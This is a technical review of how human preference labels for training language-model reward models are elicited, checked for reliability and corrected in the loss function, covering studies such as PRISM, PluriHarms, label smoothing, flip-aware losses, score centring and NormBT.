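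On a 7-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", people trained on partial return rated their agreement with its rule at 4.2 on average, while people trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Many in the partial-return group were applying a rule they only half accepted. Their answers are still accurate reports of the score so far, so they can be correctly interpreted using a loss that assumes partial return. But they would mislead another team that reused the dataset as a record of which behaviour people prefer overall, so the exact question and training materials should be kept with the data.

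Some instructions specify which quantity to judge and also define part of what counts as a good response. For example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues told labellers to prefer the shorter of two tied responses. A developer may have good reasons for giving such an instruction, but can't defend it by saying that people's values stay the same.

### What this means for language models

The usual language dataset compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and the task ends after the response. All three formulas give the same predictions under these conditions. Asking which response "reflects better decision-making" may still change people's answers, but it can't bring them closer to regret than to partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that single-step tasks mostly remove the differences they studied. Their results are therefore evidence that instructions can change how people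 judge, but they don't show which question is best for single responses.

Conversations are different because a reply affects what happens next. Suppose the user with the wine stain hasn't mentioned the fabric. One reply gives the steps for cotton, and another asks whether the shirt is cotton or silk. A labeller asked which reply is more helpful on its own could reasonably choose the steps, since they are more useful immediately. But asking about the fabric may be the better decision, and a labeller asked which reply is the better next move could choose it. The van experiments didn't test this distinction on conversations, but they suggest that it's worth testing.

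Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of chat assistants, including Bai and colleagues, trained on judgements of replies within conversations but treated each reply as a complete task, which gives all later turns a weight of zero. This is hard to justify if the score is a partial return, because rewards from later turns should count too. If labellers instead judge by regret, looking ahead to how a reply affects later turns, the score already includes that effect, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct.

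Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for language models that carry out longer tasks, which are also the tasks where regret is hardest to judge. A labeller reviewing the first hour of a programming agent's work can count the features that run, but may not notice a design decision that will cause trouble later. Labellers would probably answer more consistently if asked about immediate results, but those results matter less.

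They suggest asking both kinds of question and learning from both sets of answers. In their lottery example, answers about partial return show that winning is better than losing, and answers about regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

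## Checking that the labels measure preferences

A well-chosen question can't draw out a preference the labeller doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF labels often reflect no settled preference, and that a team should check for this before deciding how to combine them. They rely on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers close to random. Such people have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A labeller whose interface requires a choice is in much the same position.

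Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have a preference when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about open-ended judgements that depend on values, such as whether a response is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### Four kinds of label

They sort labels into four categories. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot responses, many of them on controversial subjects (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In each example, one person gave different scores out of 100 to the same response to the same prompt.

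| Category | What the label records | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
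| Measurement artifact | A failure of the labelling process, such as not reading | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the interface or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, even if it isn't settled yet | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and allow for people who differ |

The line between the first two categories depends on the content. A greeting contains almost nothing for people to have a preference about, but people could reasonably find the answer about Kanye either balanced or evasive. Whoever sorts the labels therefore has to guess what other people could plausibly care about.

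Labellers can also have stable preferences but read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If that is why they disagree, the team needs a clearer question. If they understand the question the same way and still disagree, their preferences differ, and the team has to decide how to represent that difference.

### What each check can detect

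The simplest check is to show a labeller the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, after at least 20 others and preferably in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% of a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to the cost. If a labeller's answer changes, she may have been guessing, or a different aspect of the response may have stood out the second time. She may also give the same answer because she remembers her first one.

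Swapping the positions of the two responses when a comparison is repeated also helps identify labellers who choose by position. The table shows how often five imaginary labellers would choose the same response both times.

| Labeller | Repeated in the same order | Repeated with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |
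| Always reads "helpful" as "comforting" | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the response she finds better | 100% | 100% |

Neither kind of repeat can distinguish the last three people, so consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label.

Some studies repeat a comparison and swap the order of the responses at the same time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in the opposite order after a long delay. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. This is an efficient way to confirm that ratings are stable, but when a rating changes, we can't tell whether the delay or the new order caused it. Keeping the original order for half of the repeats would separate the two effects.

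A team that randomizes the order of responses can detect a position bias across the whole group of labellers without repeating any comparisons. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with four chatbots side by side. People ranked the chatbot in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

Rewording is harder to do well because the two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" don't make a valid pair. Rewording the question or the user's prompt is safer than rewording a response, because style is part of what labellers are judging. If answers change more between wordings than between plain repeats, the wording is influencing the judgement.

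Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether groups interpret "helpful" the same way by using differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. An analyst matches people from different groups who answer similarly overall, then looks for items that the groups still answer differently. If one group consistently prefers comforting replies to questions about illness, for example, its members may interpret "helpful" differently, or they may value comfort more. The analyst can't tell which from the statistics, so the researchers also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 labellers about how they reached their answers. Another option is to ask labellers separately which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If the groups agree on both, they see the same qualities in the responses and differ only over what makes a response helpful.

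### Retest agreement after three days

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used actual preferences between responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. The ten who judged pairs again after three days couldn't see their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
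|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between the two strengths is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The screen also offered "about the same", so some of the 24 answers that didn't match may have changed to a tie instead of to the other response.

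It is tempting to read 68% as the share of labels that are real, but a retest can't measure that. Suppose a labeller picks her favourite of two responses with probability p each time and doesn't remember her earlier answer. She gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 68% when p is 80%. A labeller who has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest would also agree with herself 68% of the time. So the same result could come from mild preferences everywhere or from guesses on nearly two-thirds of the pairs. A third showing wouldn't separate these explanations, because both labellers would give three matching answers 52% of the time. A fourth would barely help (41% against 44%).

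People's views about AI in general seem steadier than their judgements of particular responses. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with your own words is easier than producing them again. But when the same people talked to four chatbots, rated them and then ranked them, they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

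Written reasons are a weaker check than they seem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

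The experiment shows that a labeller can write a sensible justification for a choice she never made, so a justification is poor evidence that she had a preference. It doesn't establish that people's first choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one response and no A or B label, and they may have forgotten which text they had picked.

### What the PRISM scores show

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs. The prompt and response were both identical in only 65 of them. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same chatbot, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

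These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only cases in which the scores had changed by 15 points or more. The link they report between content and category is also partly circular. They classified all 18 changes on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because such exchanges have little content.

Some of the changes may also have been reasonable. PRISM participants saw up to four responses in the first turn, and their scores decided which chatbot they continued with. An ordinary greeting might get 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside a warmer one. The filter matched the prompt, the response and the chatbot, but not the other responses on the screen or the earlier conversation. A labeller who scores responses relative to the alternatives would therefore look inconsistent in this analysis, though her choices between responses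 could be consistent.

### What rewording does to harm ratings

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has a cleaner design, in which the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that the two prompts in three of those pairs made equivalent requests. For those three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

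| Equivalent pair | Mean rating, version A | Mean rating, version B | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the paired ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

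This is reasonable evidence that wording affects some judgements, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much ratings change without rewording. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. The milder-sounding reactor prompt asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which a reader could take for an engineering question. Ratings went the wrong way most often on a pair about self-injury. The supposedly safer prompt in that pair included a promise to avoid the risks, which a suspicious labeller could see as a pretext.

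### Is this just random choice?

Defenders of the standard objective can reply that it doesn't assume perfect consistency, since its choice model includes a probability that people pick the worse response, which is higher when the two responses are close. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They consider preferring A in 75% of contexts a weak preference, and think training on it can be defensible. But they object that random-choice models can't distinguish weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on the wording or layout.

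The reply is fairly sound for non-attitudes. If nobody cares about a pair and everyone guesses evenly, the fitted score gap is correctly zero, and the only loss is the wasted labels. If 60% of labellers would choose A 80% of the time and the other 40% guess, 68% of the recorded labels favour A, and the fitted gap is 0.75 instead of the 1.39 it would be without guessing. Best-of-n still picks the right response. The smaller gaps matter more if guessing is concentrated on one kind of prompt, such as long technical questions, because the gaps there will be too small compared with those elsewhere.

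The reply fails when the variation depends on the screen or on surface features of the text. On each of the app and reactor pairs, over a fifth of people changed their rating by more than 30 points. The changes on the app pair went in both directions, and the mean moved by only 1.1 points, but on the reactor pair the mean moved by 14.9. More labels would average out the changes on the app pair but not the shift on the reactor pair. A preference model trained on labels with a consistent shift like that would learn to respond to the phrasing.

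A team can find out which kind of variation it has by randomly assigning repeats to unchanged, swapped and reworded versions. If agreement is 75% on each, there is no sign that the side or the wording matters. If it is 75% on unchanged pairs but 65% on swapped ones, position is influencing the choices. The side of the screen is easy to randomize during labelling, but varying the wording requires several versions of the same request.

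Systematic errors on close pairs can be especially damaging. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a public dataset and trained preference models on them. For the smaller of two networks, 40% of preferences flipped when the reversed pairs had the smallest score gaps, compared with 23% when they had the largest. The experiment shows the effect of a consistent bias rather than ordinary indecision, because it reversed every pair it selected, while guessing would reverse only about half of the close pairs.

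### Whom filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm. For each labeller, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of her ratings. They then split the labellers at the median of this ratio and repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group. The more consistent half's majority label differed from the whole group's on 17 of the 150 prompts, and the less consistent half's differed on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these together, but filtering out the less consistent half changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

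The two halves' mean ratings differ by 13.19 points. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

Removing any half of the labellers would also flip some labels. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, the majority of a random 50 of them will call it not harmful more than a quarter of the time. Close votes like this are likely in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues aimed to put 64% of the prompts at the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale.

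The ratio also doesn't measure whether labellers would give the same rating if they saw a prompt again. Suppose five self-harm prompts run from mild to severe. One labeller rates them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and another rates them all 70. If their ratings vary equally across the full set of prompts, the first labeller gets the higher inconsistency ratio, although she may be paying closer attention to severity.

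This affects how to read the strongest pattern in the data, a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people are more permissive. Alternatively, people who distinguish between mild and severe requests may give lower ratings on average than those who treat a whole theme as dangerous. In that case, the filter would remove ratings from people who make finer distinctions about harm, and the preference model would become stricter for no good reason.

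The filter doesn't obviously target a demographic group. Among 97 labellers, age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal labellers gave somewhat lower harm ratings, though traits explained only about 2% of the variance. A filter that favours strict raters could therefore shift the mix of labellers slightly, so the group's make-up and average judgements are worth comparing before and after filtering.

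Filtering on real repeats avoids the problem with themes but needs more data than most projects collect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats and a cutoff of 60% agreement, about 16% of labellers whose true agreement rate is 68% would fail by chance, while 25% of people who guess every answer would pass. Labellers who got closer pairs would fail more often, and those who always choose the longer response would pass every time. This method doesn't penalize an unusual opinion that someone holds consistently, whereas filtering by agreement between labellers, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference, can remove such opinions.

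Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest multiplying each labeller's contribution to the loss by a reliability score, which discards less data than filtering but still gives the most influence to the labellers who score best on the check. They say whether filtering or weighting improves the preference model is still an open question. A team can test filtering on its own data by training one model without the least consistent labellers and another without the same number chosen at random, then comparing the two on labels from everyone, including those it removed.

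## Correcting the pairwise loss for noise, scale and uneven updates

Some bad labels always get through filtering and into training. The standard objective can average out random errors when many people judge the same pair. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and a single label pushes the score gap towards infinity.

### Pairs with a single label

If only one labeller judges a pair and prefers A to B, the standard loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. The loss is 0.018 at a gap of 4, which corresponds to a prediction that 98.2% of labellers would choose A, and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, which corresponds to 99.97%. One judgement is hardly evidence for either percentage. If ten people judge the pair and eight choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of only 1.39.

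In practice the reward gap stays finite, because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows and teams usually stop after one pass through the data. But the gap's size depends partly on the learning rate and the number of updates, which are unrelated to what labellers prefer.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about direct preference optimization. In Sun and colleagues' summary, using the Bradley-Terry model can cause overfitting when the sampled preferences are deterministic. The odds multiplier for the best policy under a KL penalty, e^(gap/β), helps explain why. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 3,000 at a gap of 4 and about 9 million at a gap of 8. If the gap is infinite, the policy never produces B, however strong the penalty is.

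The simplest repair is *label smoothing*, which treats every label as having a fixed chance α of being wrong. The loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log σ(−gap),

and its minimum is where σ(gap) = 1 − α. If a team assumes 10% of labels are wrong, the best gap for a pair with one label is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

| Score gap | Standard loss | Loss with 10% smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
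| 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Keeping the gap finite doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained preference models with and without 10% smoothing. Smoothing lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with another. They point out that smoothing subtracts α from each comparison's push on the scores, so it also slows learning on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The loss they print differs slightly from the usual one and would put the best gap at 2.08, but the gradient they derive from it is the usual one. RewardBench only tests which response scores higher, so these results don't show whether smoothing made the size of the gaps more accurate.

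### Flipped labels

Label smoothing limits the reward gaps, but it doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer A, and one label in ten is flipped by accident. The recorded share for A is 74%, and the standard objective fits a gap of 1.05 instead of 1.39. Smoothing at 10% reduces the gap further, to 0.81, because it has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels.

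A loss can instead correct for flips by modelling how the recorded labels arose. If p = σ(gap) is the probability that a labeller truly prefers the recorded winner, and ε is the probability of a flip, then the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which is equivalent to ε = 0.05 because half of the random answers are right by chance.

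Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* and compare it with two earlier ones for direct preference optimization, cDPO and rDPO. cDPO is label smoothing, and rDPO rescales the loss so that flips cancel out on average. The table applies these losses to a preference model with ε at 10%. The middle columns show how strongly one label pushes the gap towards the recorded winner, and a negative number means training narrows the gap.

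| Loss | Push at gap −4 | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 4 | Gap fitted to a 74% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.81 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Flip-aware, fixed ε | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.39 |

Both rDPO and the flip-aware loss recover the true gap when there are many labels. With a single label, no finite gap minimises either loss, so correcting for flips doesn't replace smoothing. The flip-aware loss gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model's current scores, which helps if the label is wrong but slows learning if the scores are wrong.

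Xu and colleagues' main change is to estimate a separate ε for each pair, because a tired labeller is more likely to mislabel two long, difficult responses than two short ones. A logistic regression predicts ε from the average and difference of the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the language model and current scores. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating this regression and the main model. A pair with an estimated ε of 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 training pushes the scores against the recorded label.

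The method's weak point is that it estimates ε partly from the model's own scores. A single accidental label looks the same as an unusual opinion, so the method could reverse a minority's sincere choices because they don't fit the pattern the model has learned from everyone else. It also assumes that people's real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that outside causes such as distraction then flip some of the labels. A team could check the estimates by retesting labellers to see whether they change their answers more often on pairs with a high ε.

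Errors can also depend on who is labelling. The method in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns a reliability for each labeller and multiplies the score gap by it. At a gap of 2, a labeller with a reliability of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time. A labeller with a reliability of 0 guesses at random, and one with a reliability of −1 usually picks the worse response, choosing the better one only 12% of the time. Changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predictions the same, so the comparisons alone can't determine whether higher scores mean better or worse responses. To settle this, a team has to either make an assumption, such as that most labellers do better than chance, or add some pairs with known answers.

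### Centring the scores

The standard objective lets all of a prompt's scores move up or down together and, with one label per pair, doesn't limit their spread. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that excessive spread inside the network makes reward models generalize badly.

Apart from any added constant, a score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the *hidden state* (the list of numbers that the head reads), times the cosine of the angle between the two. Hong and colleagues found that the weight vector's length stayed close to its starting value of 1 throughout training. The gap between chosen and rejected scores therefore has to widen through changes in the hidden states, and the distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew steadily.

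Their fix adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant times the square of the average score in the batch. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related penalty that squares the sum of the two scores in each pair. The table uses a batch of two pairs to compare both with a penalty on the average squared score.

| Scores (chosen and rejected) | Square of the batch average | Squared sum for each pair | Average squared score |
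|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5, 9 and 5 | 49 | 196 | 53 |
| 9 and 5, −5 and −9 | 0 | 196 | 53 |
| 2 and −2, 2 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 and −20, 20 and −20 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Only the last column penalizes a wide gap in a centred pair. The penalty Hong and colleagues define pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, so it can't narrow a gap directly. They argue that it restrains extreme scores because its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's score, but that is the gradient of the average squared score. Their penalty does have a weak indirect effect on spread, because a batch with several high-scoring prompts has a high average. Over many random batches, this discourages some prompts from having much higher scores than others.

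Whatever the mechanism, they report better results. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs, with another preference model, ArmoRM, supplying the true preferences. They then tested each one on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. The penalty improved agreement with ArmoRM in all four combinations, and the hidden states' lengths varied less. (Hong and colleagues call poor performance on the new material over-optimisation, but it is closer to ordinary overfitting, since no policy is involved.)

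They also trained policies on the scores. With 8-billion-parameter preference models, the penalty made the policy's responses 40% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, by 7%. The reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the policy's other responses to the same prompt, which cancels any constant added to every score for that prompt. The improvement must therefore come from a change in how the preference model ranks or spaces the responses, not from centring itself.

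Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on a 2-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference in average RewardBench accuracy, which was 72.2% with the penalty and 72.3% without. Zhang and colleagues tried their version at weights up to 0.1 on a model that judges responses about images as well as text, and left it out of their default recipe. These results give little reason to expect the penalty to improve accuracy on a standard benchmark. They don't contradict Hong and colleagues' results, which concern unfamiliar responses and trained policies.

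Centring still makes scores easier to read, as long as nobody takes zero to mean "acceptable". Even if both responses to a prompt are excellent, the pairwise penalty pulls their scores towards opposite sides of zero.

### Why some pairs have larger updates

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap depends only on the gap. But how much a pair of responses changes the network's weights also depends on how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are.

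Xie and colleagues derive this for the head. Write h₁ and h₂ for the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and w for the head's weights. The gap is w·(h₁ − h₂), because any constant in the head cancels. Its derivative with respect to w is h₁ − h₂, so the size of the update to the head, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

(1 − σ(gap)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the distance between the two hidden states, which is large when the network represents the responses very differently. For the rest of the network, the update is at most a constant times the same product, provided that the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights. Xie and colleagues also measured the updates and found that, among pairs with similar score gaps, those with larger distances had larger updates.

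This matters because a small difference in the text can make a big difference in quality. In one example, two Go functions for finding a number's largest prime factor are identical except that one tests whether j is prime and the other tests n, and only the one that tests j works. A refusal and a harmful answer, by contrast, differ in almost every word. On RewardBench, the Reasoning category, which includes code, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

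Their method, *NormBT*, multiplies each pair's loss by

(average distance) / (this pair's distance).

At each step, the running average keeps 90% of its old value and takes the other 10% from the current batch. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't reduce the loss by changing the distance used to compute the weight.

Suppose the model scores two pairs in the wrong order, both with a score gap of −1. Their distances are 2 and 20, and the running average is 11. The last two rows show how much updating only the head would change each gap at a learning rate of 0.01.

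| | Distance 2 | Distance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Head update, standard loss | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| NormBT weight | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Head update, NormBT | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Change in gap, standard loss | 0.03 | 2.92 |
| Change in gap, NormBT | 0.16 | 1.61 |

NormBT makes the updates to the head equal, but the distant pair's reward gap still changes ten times as much as the close pair's, because the same change to the head has more effect on hidden states that are further apart. Under the standard loss, the distant pair's gap changes a hundred times as much. To make both gaps change equally, each pair's loss would have to be divided by the square of the distance, which would give very close pairs very large weights.

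### How much NormBT helps

Xie and colleagues trained two base models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Unified-Feedback combines many public sources, and the Skywork set is narrower and more carefully curated. They tuned the learning rate of the standard loss separately to make the comparison fair. The table gives RewardBench accuracy.

| Base model and data | Average, standard | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, NormBT |
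|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the derivation predicts. Other categories mostly changed little, although with Llama on the Skywork data, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs and found similar gains of 1.5 points on average (±0.6) and 5.2 on Reasoning (±2.1).

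On Unified-Feedback, NormBT also had a higher average accuracy than label smoothing and two losses that use the difference in the responses' ratings as a margin. Normalizing all the hidden states before the head did not change the average, and clipping large updates raised it by only 0.4 points. Without the running average, NormBT's accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below that of the standard loss, because distances drift during training and change the effective learning rate.

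In best-of-n sampling with n up to about 400, a larger preference model also gave higher scores to the responses selected by the NormBT model than to those selected with any of the other losses. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between responses, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0%. In its hard category, where the worse response has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%. Both hard-category figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so balancing the updates did little to stop the model from rewarding style.

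The experiments used small models and plain stochastic gradient descent. Larger projects usually use Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. Adam doesn't change the balance between the pairs in a batch, so the problem should remain, but the size of the benefit could differ. Xie and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the scores.

The more serious risk is that NormBT also gives more weight to labels that are guesses. Two responses can have close hidden states because they differ in one decisive detail, or because they are near-duplicates that gave the labeller no basis for choosing, and NormBT increases the weight of both kinds of pair. Xie and colleagues used curated data that excluded pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that noisy or near-duplicate pairs need careful handling. Before using NormBT on human labels, a team could compare retest agreement on close and distant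 pairs. If agreement on the close pairs is near 50%, NormBT will mostly increase the weight of guesses.

### Is the Bradley-Terry form needed?

These corrections all keep the score gap and the sigmoid. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question whether a preference model needs either. They argue that the model only has to be *order consistent*, meaning that it gives the higher score to whichever response is truly better. The scores can then be any increasing function of true quality, and the predicted probabilities can be wrong.

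Since nobody can observe true quality, they prove that a reward model can learn to order responses correctly by agreeing with the labels, provided that labellers are more often right when the true gap is larger. But the guarantee requires very clean data. If the model agrees with 99.9% of the labels, and each label has at least a 99.5% chance of being right, the theorem guarantees the correct order for 86% of pairs. Human labellers agree with one another only about 73% of the time, so their labels are much noisier than this, and the case for dropping the Bradley-Terry form depends more on the experiments.

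Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It treats every response as a separate example, marked as a winner or a loser, and learns to predict which it was from the prompt and response alone. The log-odds of winning become the score. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(chosen score) − log σ(−rejected score).

Unlike the standard loss, the classifier's loss depends on the level of the scores. A pair scored 5 and 4 and a pair scored 0.5 and −0.5 both have a standard loss of 0.31, but their classifier losses are 4.02 and 0.95. The classifier therefore centres the scores without a separate penalty. It doesn't solve the problem of single labels, because a response that won its only comparison still has no finite best score.

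In the earlier wine stain example, responses A, B and C won 75%, 50% and 25% of their comparisons. A classifier that can score each response separately would give them 1.10, 0 and −1.10, while the standard objective gives them 0.76, 0 and −0.76. Both rank the responses in the same order, but under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the classifier's scores raise the policy's odds of A over C by a factor of 81, compared with about 21 for the standard scores.

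The classifier also doesn't account for the quality of the responses each one is compared against. If A faces only excellent responses and wins 30% of the time, while B faces only poor ones and wins 90%, the classifier will tend to score B higher even if A is better. Random pairing evens this out on average. A team that chooses pairs adaptively can't rely on that, so it has more reason to keep a loss based on the gap between the two responses' scores.

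### What 12,000 runs found

Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier in more than 12,000 setups. They varied the language model that wrote the responses (six), the dataset (Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness prompts), how they sampled the responses, the number of labels and their error rate. To limit computation, they trained small models on fixed text features instead of retraining a whole language model each time. They used a neural network for the Bradley-Terry loss, and both a similar network and LightGBM decision trees for the classifier. Existing preference models supplied the labels and scored the responses chosen by best-of-500 sampling.

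The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Real projects probably have a higher error rate than that. If Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed only through independent mistakes, their 72.6% agreement would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong.

This is surprising because the simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which should have favoured the loss derived from it. Evidently, having the right choice model doesn't guarantee the best ranking from a limited number of noisy labels. But the simulated errors were random mistakes about a single true score. The runs included no differences in taste between labellers and no habit of clicking the longer response, which a classifier would learn just as the standard objective does. The experiments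 also don't show whether the advantage holds when a team trains the whole language model, whose features can adapt to either loss.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

The winner and loser don't have to answer the same prompt to train a classifier or, strictly speaking, to apply the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained both kinds of model on random pairs of responses to different prompts. Both selected better responses than when trained on the usual same-prompt pairs.

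Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts helps because the gaps in quality are larger. Two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so many labels are wrong. In the longer version of their paper, they assume that scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution and that the probability of a labeller preferring one response is the sigmoid of the difference in scores. If the standard deviation for a prompt is 1, labellers choose correctly 67.5% of the time. If prompts' average scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1, comparisons across prompts raise this to 72.5%.

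Two further tests support the explanation. The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and built pairs either from the two middle-ranked responses or from the best and the worst. Replacing the middle-ranked pairs with comparisons across prompts helped a great deal, while replacing the best-and-worst pairs made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps nearly as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is likely to be common.

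The main doubt is whether people can compare responses to different prompts. They might choose the response to the more interesting question, or the one on a subject they know. The simulated labeller scored every response, so it could compare a limerick with tax advice as reliably as it compared two limericks. But if it was trained on comparisons within prompts, the differences in its score levels between prompts were partly arbitrary.

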